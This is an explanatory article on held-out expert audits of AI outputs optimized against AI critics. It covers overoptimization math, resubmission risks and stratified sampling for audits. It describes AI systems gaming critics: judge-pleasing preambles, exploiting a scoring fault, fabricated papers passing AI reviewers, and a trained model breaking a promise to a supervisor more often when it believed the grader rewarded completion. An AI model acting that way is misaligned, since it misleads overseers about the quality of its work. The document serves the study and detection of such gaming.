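# Held-out expert audits of AI outputs optimized against AI critics

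## What a held-out expert audit is

In a held-out expert audit, human specialists judge a sample of an AI system's work, and nobody uses their verdicts to train or select the system. The audit tests whether work that an AI reviewer approves is sound. It is needed because developers often build AI systems by having one model score what another writes and adjusting the writing model until its scores go up. Scores can rise because the work got better or because it came to suit the scoring model's weaknesses, and the scores alone do not separate the two cases.

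Suppose a company wants a language model, an AI system that produces text, to write research reports. A second model reads each report and scores it between 0 and 1. The first model is the generator and the second is the critic, which much of the literature calls a judge, grader or verifier. The company trains the generator on the critic's scores and accepts any report that scores above 0.8. The accepted reports are its approved outputs.

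In a real project close to this, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*) trained a generator at Meta to write research plans. The critic was a frozen copy of the same model from before training. For each research goal, the critic had a list of ten requirements that another model had extracted from a published paper. The generator could not see the list. The score was the share of requirements the plan met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

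### Three ways of optimizing against a critic

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes several reports on the same assignment, the critic scores them, and a training algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce text like the high-scoring reports. Goel and colleagues had their generator write eight plans for each goal and rewarded each plan according to its score relative to the others. The critic's preferences affect everything the generator writes afterwards, including reports that no critic scores.

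Picking the best of many candidates does not change the generator. The company asks for fifty reports on one topic and keeps the one with the highest score. If one of them contains an error that the critic scores as a strength, that report has an advantage over the other forty-nine. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did something similar at OpenAI with a model that reviews computer code. They searched over 28 samples per input and kept the best-scoring reviews.

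The remaining method is revision, in which the critic returns comments along with its score and the generator rewrites the report, repeating until the critic approves. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested five such rounds on college application essays, with the same model as writer and critic. With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores rose well above those of human readers, whose ratings fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are old now, but the experiment established that the critic's score can diverge from quality without any training.

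A report that has been through any of these processes is a critic-optimized output.

Much of the evidence about misled reviewers comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Forty contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each output a number predicting how much the contractors would like it. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning with that number as the reward, on prompts without human labels. A reward model is thus a critic that imitates human preferences, and it inherits the limits of the people it imitates.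 Whether RLHF also teaches models to mislead their evaluators is a separate empirical question.

In the newer practice a language model with written criteria takes the place of the reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks such a critic's score into a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the critic rewards apart from quality, such as length, flattery, or statements in the text that it does what was asked. Noise is random error. In this notation, reward hacking is a rise in the average bias term during training. The company sees only the total, so it needs another estimate of true quality.

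### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

For some outputs, a mechanical check supplies that estimate. If a report comes with a program, the company can test the program. If it comes with a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

Even tests and formal proofs leave some things unchecked. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as correct only when it meets every requirement of its task, and notes that complex code has an endless list of requirements, such as handling empty inputs, particular numbers and other edge cases. A test suite checks only a sample of them. With a formal proof, the computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the report claims in prose. In the human evaluation in *FormalAlign* (2024), four Lean experts judged 80 pairs of formal and prose statements,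 taking about three hours each, and were right 79.58% of the time on average.

Most of a research report is harder to check mechanically than either of these. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks are those where someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. According to the essay *benchmarking real work*, a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear, or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached a clear goal. The company's reports have both problems. No settled standard exists for judging whether a finding is important, and although one exists for judging whether an experiment ruled out the rival explanation,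 a specialist may need a day to apply it.

Checking only the crisp parts of a task does not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches another model for bad behavior. Someone has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results, even though the task looks crisp.

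They also identify tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people get it right even though they can't say how. Judging what a body of experiments implies can be hard even for a whole profession. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a light-carrying aether that does not exist. An expert's verdict on a research argument is therefore fallible evidence about whether the argument is sound.

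### The three conditions

An expert review is a held-out audit if its verdicts are not used in training, its reviewers have the relevant expertise, and its sample is chosen by a stated rule.

Keeping verdicts out of training also means not using them to choose between versions of the model. If the company trains ten versions of its generator and releases the one the experts liked best, that version's lead is partly luck with those particular experts and reports, so the same verdicts will overstate its quality. Goel and colleagues used scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to decide when to stop training, and ran their expert study once, at the end. Only the experts' verdicts were held out, because Claude's scores had helped to choose the version under study.

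In an early precedent that also held out people, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers who had produced no training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. These labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did. New reviewers are still the safer choice, since a generator may have learned the preferences of the people whose labels trained it.

What counts as expertise depends on the work. For machine-learning plans, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 people, from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three who knew the topic judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each judgment. Each expert also rated their confidence in their own assessment from 1 to 5. Pan and colleagues needed readers of personal essays, so they hired native English speakers with a background in the humanities and first tested them on essays of known quality.

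The experts must also judge the outputs themselves, because if they use a language model, the verdicts come from another AI critic. During a pilot, Goel and colleagues caught an annotator doing this. They then strictly banned the practice and hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, so that if someone pasted the task into a model, its response would reveal this.

The sampling rule lets the company generalize from the reports that someone read to the ones that nobody read. For example, the rule might be to draw two hundred reports at random from all those approved in March. Picking reports that look interesting doesn't allow this, because the person choosing may favor ones that are short, familiar or already suspicious. A careful audit also specifies who reads what. Pan and colleagues shuffled their essays, randomly assigned three readers to each, and made sure that no reader saw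 two drafts of the same essay.

### Labeling, spot checks and second critics

A held-out audit differs from labeling for training in how the verdicts are used, even when the same specialists read the same reports with the same care. Once a reward model learns from the verdicts, training pushes the generator toward whatever the labelers approved, including mistakes, so their later approval is no longer independent evidence of quality.

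In a spot check, developers look through a few outputs for problems. Goel and colleagues did one after removing a penalty that kept the generator close to its original behavior. In a trial on a smaller model, Claude's scores rose from 23.3 to 29.7, so they inspected the plans by eye and saw no noticeable reward hacking. A spot check can reveal a glaring failure, but it cannot yield a failure rate unless someone has decided in advance which plans to read and what counts as a failure.

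A second AI critic is the strongest alternative to an expert audit because it is fast, cheap and able to read every output. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained generators against a weak critic and had a panel of three leading models grade the same answers. At each checkpoint, they looked at the requirements that the weak critic had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. Over training, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so the panel detected a problem that the training score did not show.

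But the paper calls the panel a stronger reference and "not ground truth", and another of its results supports that caution. When the researchers trained a generator against a stronger critic, AI judges given the list of requirements preferred the trained model, while those without the list preferred the original. The verdict can depend just as much on which model is the judge. In the project at Meta, Claude 4 Sonnet preferred the trained generator's plans in 52% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 80%. The majority vote of these models agreed only weakly with the human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Goel and colleagues add that a developer training a frontier model has no stronger model to use and would need human experts for these steps too.

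### The two questions

An audit can measure how many approved outputs are flawed or whether quality rose along with the critic's score. These two measurements can give very different results, and they need different samples.

Someone who intends to rely on approved reports needs to know how many of them are flawed. To find out, the company draws a random sample of only approved reports, and experts count those with errors that matter. If they find such errors in 30 of 200 reports, the observed flaw rate is 15%, before any correction for flaws they missed.

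To learn whether quality rose, the company needs reports on the same assignments from before and after the optimization, and experts who don't know which is which. Training might cut the flaw rate from 40% to 25%, which is a real improvement but leaves a quarter of the reports flawed. Or the average score might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while the flaw rate stays at 5%, which would mean the reports were already good and the higher score didn't reflect fewer flaws.

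The comparison is easier to get right, because a constant error cancels out of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that an AI critic's fixed bias shifts its whole curve by the same amount, so the bias cannot make the gap between two judges widen during training. The same reasoning applies to human judges. The experts in the project at Meta were lenient, and tended to mark a requirement as met if the plan addressed it at all. They credited the trained model's plans with 79.8% of the requirements and the original model's with 73.8%. Three AI critics, grading the trained model on the full test set, put its figure between 23% and 41%. Uniform leniency would not explain the six-point difference between the two models, but 79.8% is not a usable estimate of how many requirements the plans met. The error no longer cancels if the leniency itself changes, for instance if reviewers forgive more in a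 report that training has made more polished.

In Goel and colleagues' study, experts compared plans that the guidelines identified only as A or B, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of judgments. Where all three experts agreed, the trained model's plans won for 31 goals and lost for 2. The gain was uneven, as experts found its plans sounder in 72.5% of comparisons but more feasible in only 36.4%. These preferences don't measure how often the plans are flawed, since the better of two plans may still fail. They also apply only to the version from step 100 of training. The critic's score kept rising after that, but from about step 120 Claude's score began to diverge from it. A company that had trained for longer because the critic's score was rising could not have claimed the 70% result for its own generator.

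## How optimization concentrates errors where the critic misses them

If a critic overrates one report in twenty, about 5% of a random sample of reports will be overrated. The share will be higher among the top-scoring reports, because overrating a report raises its score.

### The best of 100 candidates

A simple model can quantify this effect. In it, a report's score is its true quality plus an error that combines the critic's bias and noise. Quality and error vary independently from report to report, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The company generates 100 reports on one topic and keeps the one with the highest score.

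The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning report scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, or about 1.77. The critic therefore overrates the report the company keeps by about 1.77 on average, even though its errors average zero over the whole pool.

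Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the critic's error. The fraction shrinks when candidates are closer in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.5 and the critic stayed the same, the winner would score 2.80 but have an expected quality of 0.56, so four fifths of its lead would be error.

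In both cases, the winner is still better than a randomly chosen report, though in the first case it is worse than the 2.51 that a perfect critic would have achieved. As long as errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, adding candidates always raises the winner's expected quality, even as the overrating grows.

### Rare but large errors

If the critic occasionally makes an enormous mistake, a report can reach a very high score either by being excellent or by being ordinary and hugely overrated. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal one. If the critic's errors are heavy-tailed and report quality is not, nearly all the reports above a high enough score will be ordinary ones that the critic hugely overrated.

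Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They assumed that error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, and they considered only outputs that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of those outputs falls back to the average of all outputs, so the gain from selection vanishes. If error is still independent but its tail is light enough, average quality instead rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

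Kwa and colleagues also looked at two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 generated texts scores that were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the theorem on light tails assumes that error and quality are independent, and the researchers doubt that this is true in practice.

A critic that scores from 0 to 1 can fail in much the same way as one with heavy-tailed errors, although its own errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, a feature that earns the top score regardless of quality, and the rest follow the normal model. The winner's expected quality then depends on the number of candidates as follows.

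| Candidates | Normal errors only | With an exploit in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The exploit hardly matters with 10 candidates, but with 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one contains it, and that candidate wins. If a company had tested its critic on 200 ordinary reports, there is only an 18% chance that the exploit would have appeared in any of them.

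### Resubmitting until the critic approves

Revision can produce false approvals even when the critic rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the generator cannot solve a certain problem, so every attempt is flawed, and the critic passes 5% of flawed attempts. If the generator submits 20 attempts and the verdicts are independent, the critic rejects them all with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. It therefore approves at least one flawed answer 64% of the time.

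The effect on the flaw rate can be large. For example, a generator might always solve 50 of 100 problems and never solve the other 50, while the critic approves every sound answer and 5% of flawed ones. With one attempt per problem, the critic approves 50 sound answers and on average 2.5 flawed ones, a flaw rate of about 5%. With up to 20 attempts per problem and the same critic accuracy on each attempt, it approves 50 sound answers and on average 32 flawed ones, a flaw rate of 39%.

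The 64% figure assumes that the critic's errors are independent across attempts. If the critic passed every attempt at 5% of the problems and none at the rest, 20 attempts would succeed no more often than one. A generator that receives comments with each rejection may need fewer than 20 attempts to reach 64%, because it can change whatever the critic objected to without fixing the underlying flaw. Systems that resubmit mathematical proofs to an AI verifier run this risk, which is one reason to audit the proofs the verifier approves.

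### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized GPT-3 models against these smaller reward models.

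The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller model went on climbing. To express the amount of optimization, the researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original generator's. For the best of n candidates it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates. Writing d for its square root, they found that two formulas fit the gold score:

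best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how fast the critic's errors erode it. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers fitted that formula to selections from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Independent normal errors cannot make quality fall, so the critic's errors must have had some other structure.

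*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on preference data, so overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model.

Training the critic on more data improves quality slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and critics trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fits the data for their smallest critic almost as well,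 and would put the figure at 150 million.

Quality does not always rise and then fall. Depending on which outputs the critic overrates, it can also rise throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A critic that overrates every report by the same amount does no harm because it still ranks them correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

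### Recent demonstrations

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes AI systems that reviewed contracts and code in commercial use. An optimizer repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a contract-reviewing agent and kept versions that scored well. Part of the score came from an AI judge that compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. The optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding defects did not change. The test suites had only 9 to 100 cases, and the figures come from single runs. But rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump this large.

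Another optimizer in Wahi's account replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These constant 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken version. The optimizer exploited a fault in the scoring software just as it would a weakness in the judge.

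In the medical experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the critic checked answers against a list of requirements and added up the points. Training raised a small model's score on such lists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether the answer made the right decision for that patient. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

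The researchers had found the incentive before any training, when they edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. An answer could therefore earn a higher reward by replacing its most important advice with a mention of something else. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so this is still weaker evidence than an expert audit.

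A generator can get unsound work past a critic even without training against it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that never took place. It used either one of five strategies, such as exaggerating gains or hiding a gap in a proof, or all five together. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

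Papers with exaggerated gains were accepted most often. The reviewers accepted 67.0% of them at a threshold that matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and 82.0% at a slightly lower threshold, above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance. The reviewers also gave passing scores to papers they had doubts about. o3 raised integrity concerns about 38.4% of the papers with exaggerated gains and still gave a third of those papers an acceptance-level score.

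Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve this. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew an integrity concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. The share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%, although some of the additional papers accepted may have been real. The best detector was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

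These reviewers are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the generator received no feedback from them. The least successful strategy had a 32.0% acceptance rate at the stricter threshold. If verdicts were independent, a generator submitting five papers at that rate would have an 85% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Generators that target the grader

None of these mechanisms requires the generator to represent the critic, but some models do represent it and act on what they have learned about its preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that seeks the critic's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the critic rewards that goal.

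The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

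The models came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Sensitivity to the grader also rose over the run in tests of coding style, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some coding tasks and mixed on others, so these results don't establish a general rate for trained models.

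Reward-seeking matters for audits because it could persist when the critic changes. A generator that has learned which phrases one critic scores highly loses that advantage under a new critic, but one that has learned to infer what critics reward can use the same strategy again. Such a generator might also behave differently on tasks where it predicts that experts will check the work. A company should therefore avoid marking audited tasks in any way the generator can detect.

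### Why earlier agreement does not carry over

Developers often validate a critic before using it by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, which measures agreement only on the outputs that existed at the time. In the model with normal errors, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all candidates but only 0.39 across the winners of many 100-candidate contests. The critic is the same, but selection has left only reports that score highly, many of them because of error.

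Training can have a similar effect. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their weak critic with their three-model panel on 1,000 medical prompts. The two agreed on 82.9% of the requirements, and the weak critic wrongly credited 10.3%. The panel later rejected 65% of newly credited requirements. That percentage is of a different total, but it would have been hard to predict from the earlier figures.

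The same can happen when a developer optimizes the critic itself. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 code directories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, they matched 51.9% of the time. Another model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54, so the second figure only partly measures agreement with people.

A validated critic can nevertheless be useful for training. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, built a critic that checks how-to instructions for failures serious enough to prevent someone from achieving the goal. It agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. Training against it raised three models' scores by more than 10 points, without systematic losses on 12 standard tests. But the benchmark that measured the gain used the same kind of critic. The standard tests suggest that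 broad damage is unlikely, but they don't measure how many of the newly approved instructions would work.

The audit therefore has to sample outputs from the same optimization process the company uses. If the company picks the best of 100 reports, experts should judge reports selected that way. If it allows 20 revisions, they should judge the versions the critic approved. Moving from 100 candidates to 10,000 is further optimization, even with the same generator and critic, so earlier audit results no longer apply.

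### A second critic as a check

A second AI critic that played no part in the optimization can also score these outputs. Suppose it scores only the winning report in the selection model. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, its average score is 1.77, the true quality, and the difference between the two critics' scores equals the full overrating. If half the variance of each critic's error comes from a shared cause, the second critic's average score is 2.66, and the difference is only half the overrating. If the critics share all their errors, both give 3.55 and there is no difference.

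Critics share some of their errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a judge from the same model family as the training critic detected a smaller loss than a judge from another family did. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. Their weak critic gave about seven times as many as their strong one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Both critics accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The count includes only errors that the panel recognized, so it omits any that all three panel models missed.

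Combining critics has the same limit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a trained model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. For one model, reinforcement learning raised this rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Training against the average of several reward models reduced it to 49.8%, still well above the original rate. They attribute the weakness of a related method, which looks for disagreement between reward models, to biases that the models share from their training data.

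Critics that differ can contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different families compared answers from before and after training without seeing the list of requirements. On medical questions, both preferred the answers from before training. On scientific questions, one judge preferred those answers in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. A company using only one of these judges would not have seen this disagreement.

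A second critic works best against an exploit that is already known. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers earned high scores by stating that they were correct. At one checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the critic's score could no longer rank them. The researchers searched for such phrases and had another model regrade the answers that contained them, quoting the text that supported each point, and the scores fell. But someone had to notice the exploit before they could know which phrases to search for.

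A second critic still costs less than expert review. It can grade outputs throughout training, as in *Rubric Dropout*, where it did so every 20 steps, and a widening gap between its scores and the training critic's is a good reason to stop and call in experts. Mahmoud and colleagues found an even cheaper signal that needs no second critic. They had the generator write answers with the list of requirements in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the list was hidden. In all four training runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The evidence for the signal is its agreement with the panel, so it has not been shown to detect anything the panel would miss.

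A second critic is a check only while its verdicts aren't used to produce or select reports. If the company starts returning every report that the second critic rejects, the two together become one stricter critic. Suppose each independently passes 5% of flawed attempts, so that the pair passes 0.25%. With 20 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, the generator gets a flawed answer past both critics 5% of the time, compared with 64% for one critic. With 1,000 attempts, it gets one past both 92% of the time.

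## Choosing which outputs the experts review

A company with 10,000 approved reports might afford 200 expert reviews. Which 200 it picks determines what it can estimate from the verdicts. A sample that measures the overall flaw rate well will probably miss a rare exploit, while a sample that is good for finding exploits gives only a rough estimate of the overall rate.

### A random sample of approved outputs

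In a simple random sample, every approved report is equally likely to be selected, so the share of flawed reports in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all 10,000. This holds whatever the flaws are, so the company doesn't need a theory of how its critic fails.

The design is weak against rare flaws. If a fraction p of the approved reports is flawed, a sample of n reports contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that probability has to be 0.05 or less:

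n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Flaw rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, the number of reviews needed is close to 3/p. The formula assumes that experts recognize every flaw they read, so a real audit needs more reviews. By the same formula, if more than 1.5% of the reports were flawed, the chance of finding no flaws in 200 reviews would be below 5%.

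Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. Kaur shows that below a calculable rate of harm, a clean result is uninformative on any benchmark of feasible size, and that a more discriminating test helps more than a larger one. Auditors can make an audit more discriminating by reviewing the outputs most likely to be flawed. Suppose 1% of approved reports are flawed and all of those are in the top-scoring tenth. Then 10% of the reports in that tenth are flawed, so reviewing 29 of them is about as likely to find a flaw as reviewing 299 drawn from the whole set.

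### Strata by critic score

Stratified sampling divides the reports into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The company then weights each stratum's flaw rate by the stratum's share of all reports:

overall flaw rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

The critic's scores can define the strata even if they are badly wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about strata based on a model's confidence in its own answers. The estimate is valid because the draw within each stratum is random and the weights are correct. If the scores carry no information about flaws, stratifying by them does not make the estimate more precise, but it does not bias it either.

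How many reviews each stratum gets does matter. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice test where they knew its true accuracy, 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each got labels in proportion to its size. Most answers fell into a few large strata, and equal allocation gave too many labels to the small ones.

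Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend proportional allocation as a starting point in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They tested it on three datasets of human preferences, using ten score bands in each group of items. Without the bands, the mean squared error was between 7% and 62% higher for the same number of labels. Using more bands can increase the error, however. With only 100 labels on one dataset, ten bands per group left 30 of 40 strata with two labels each, and five bands gave a smaller error.

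A company that has some idea of the flaw rates can improve on proportional allocation. The best allocation for estimating the overall rate is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

reviews in a stratum = total reviews × NS / (sum of NS over all strata)

N is the number of reports in the stratum, and S is the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) for yes-or-no verdicts. A stratum gets more reviews if it is larger or if its reports differ more in whether they are flawed.

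Suppose the company suspects a flaw rate of 30% among its 1,000 top-scored reports and 5% among the other 9,000. S is 0.458 in the top stratum and 0.218 in the other, so NS is 458 and 1,962. The top stratum therefore gets 458/2,420, or about 19%, of the 200 reviews, which is 38, and the other stratum gets 162. Although the top reports are six times as likely to be flawed, most of the uncertainty about the overall rate comes from the stratum that holds 90% of the reports.

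This allocation modestly reduces the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, from 1.9 points with a simple random sample to 1.7. The company would need about 237 randomly drawn reports to reach 1.7 points.

Neyman's formula requires flaw rates that nobody knows before the audit, and estimating them from the critic can either reduce or increase the audit's error. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with 250 labels per system. Allocating labels according to the automatic scorer's uncertainty reduced the error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. The scorer's uncertainty was close to zero for that system's top-scored answers, so the rule cut their labels from 25 to 5, even though human annotators had found that 23% of those answers lacked support in the cited evidence.

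Optimization makes this failure more likely, because it pushes outputs toward those the critic rates wrongly but with high confidence. A related rule in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to the categories where an AI judge best predicts human ratings. That saves money as long as the judge remains reliable there. In an audit of critic-optimized work, the critic may no longer be reliable where it used to be, so each stratum should keep a minimum number of reviews however well the critic did on it before.

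### Searching for exploitation of the critic

A company that mainly wants to know whether its generator has learned to exploit the critic should put far more than 38 reviews in the top stratum. Each review there is six times as likely to find a flaw, and reports containing an exploit that raises scores will land there. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 top-scored reports contain a new exploit and none of the others do. The table compares five ways of allocating the 200 reviews.

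| Allocation | Top stratum | Other reports | Standard error of overall rate | Flawed reports in sample | Chance of including the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 | about 180 | 1.9 points | 15 | 33% |
| Proportional | 20 | 180 | 1.8 points | 15 | 34% |
| Neyman | 38 | 162 | 1.7 points | 19.5 | 54% |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 2.0 points | 35 | 88% |
| Search | 160 | 40 | 3.1 points | 50 | 97% |

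The company can still estimate the overall rate from the search allocation if it weights each verdict by the inverse of the report's selection probability. Each of the 160 top reports had a 16% chance of selection, so it represents 6.25 reports. Each of the 40 others represents 225. If experts find 48 flawed reports in the top stratum and 2 in the other, the estimate is 48 × 6.25 + 2 × 225 = 750 flawed reports out of 10,000, or 7.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 50 out of 200, or 25%.

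The large weights make the estimate fragile. One more flaw among the 40 lower-scored reports would raise it by 2.25 points. There is a 13% chance that those 40 contain no flaw, which would make the estimate about 3%.

Reweighting also requires that every report had some chance of selection. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) chooses items for expensive ratings as it goes, but keeps every selection probability above zero. Suppose the company instead reviewed all 1,000 top reports and nothing else, and found 300 flaws. The overall flaw rate could then be anything from 3% to 93%, according to the bounds that Choi and colleagues derive for unreviewed items.

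Outputs can be stratified by the number of attempts the generator needed, as well as by critic score. In the earlier resubmission example, the generator solves a problem either on the first attempt or never, so every answer that the critic approves on a later attempt is flawed. Critic scores might not separate these answers from the sound ones, but the number of attempts does. The separation would be less clean with real generators, which sometimes fix their mistakes, but a company that allows revision should still record the number of attempts and sample heavily from reports that needed many.

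### Representative and enriched audits

An audit that favors difficult or suspicious cases is called enriched. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, ran an enriched audit and a representative one on the same automatic scorer and reached different assessments of it. The scorer flagged unsupported claims in six models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists, under six kinds of prompt. The enriched audit had 550 responses and favored those to prompts that put pressure on the model and those that the scorer had passed to an AI judge as ambiguous. The representative audit took 48 responses for each kind of prompt, eight from each model.

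The scorer's precision, the share of its flags that the audit upheld, was 0.667 for the neutral prompt in the enriched audit and 0.958 in the representative audit. For the Authority prompt, it was 0.633 and 0.966, respectively. Of the six prompts, Authority had the second-lowest precision in the enriched audit and the highest in the representative audit.

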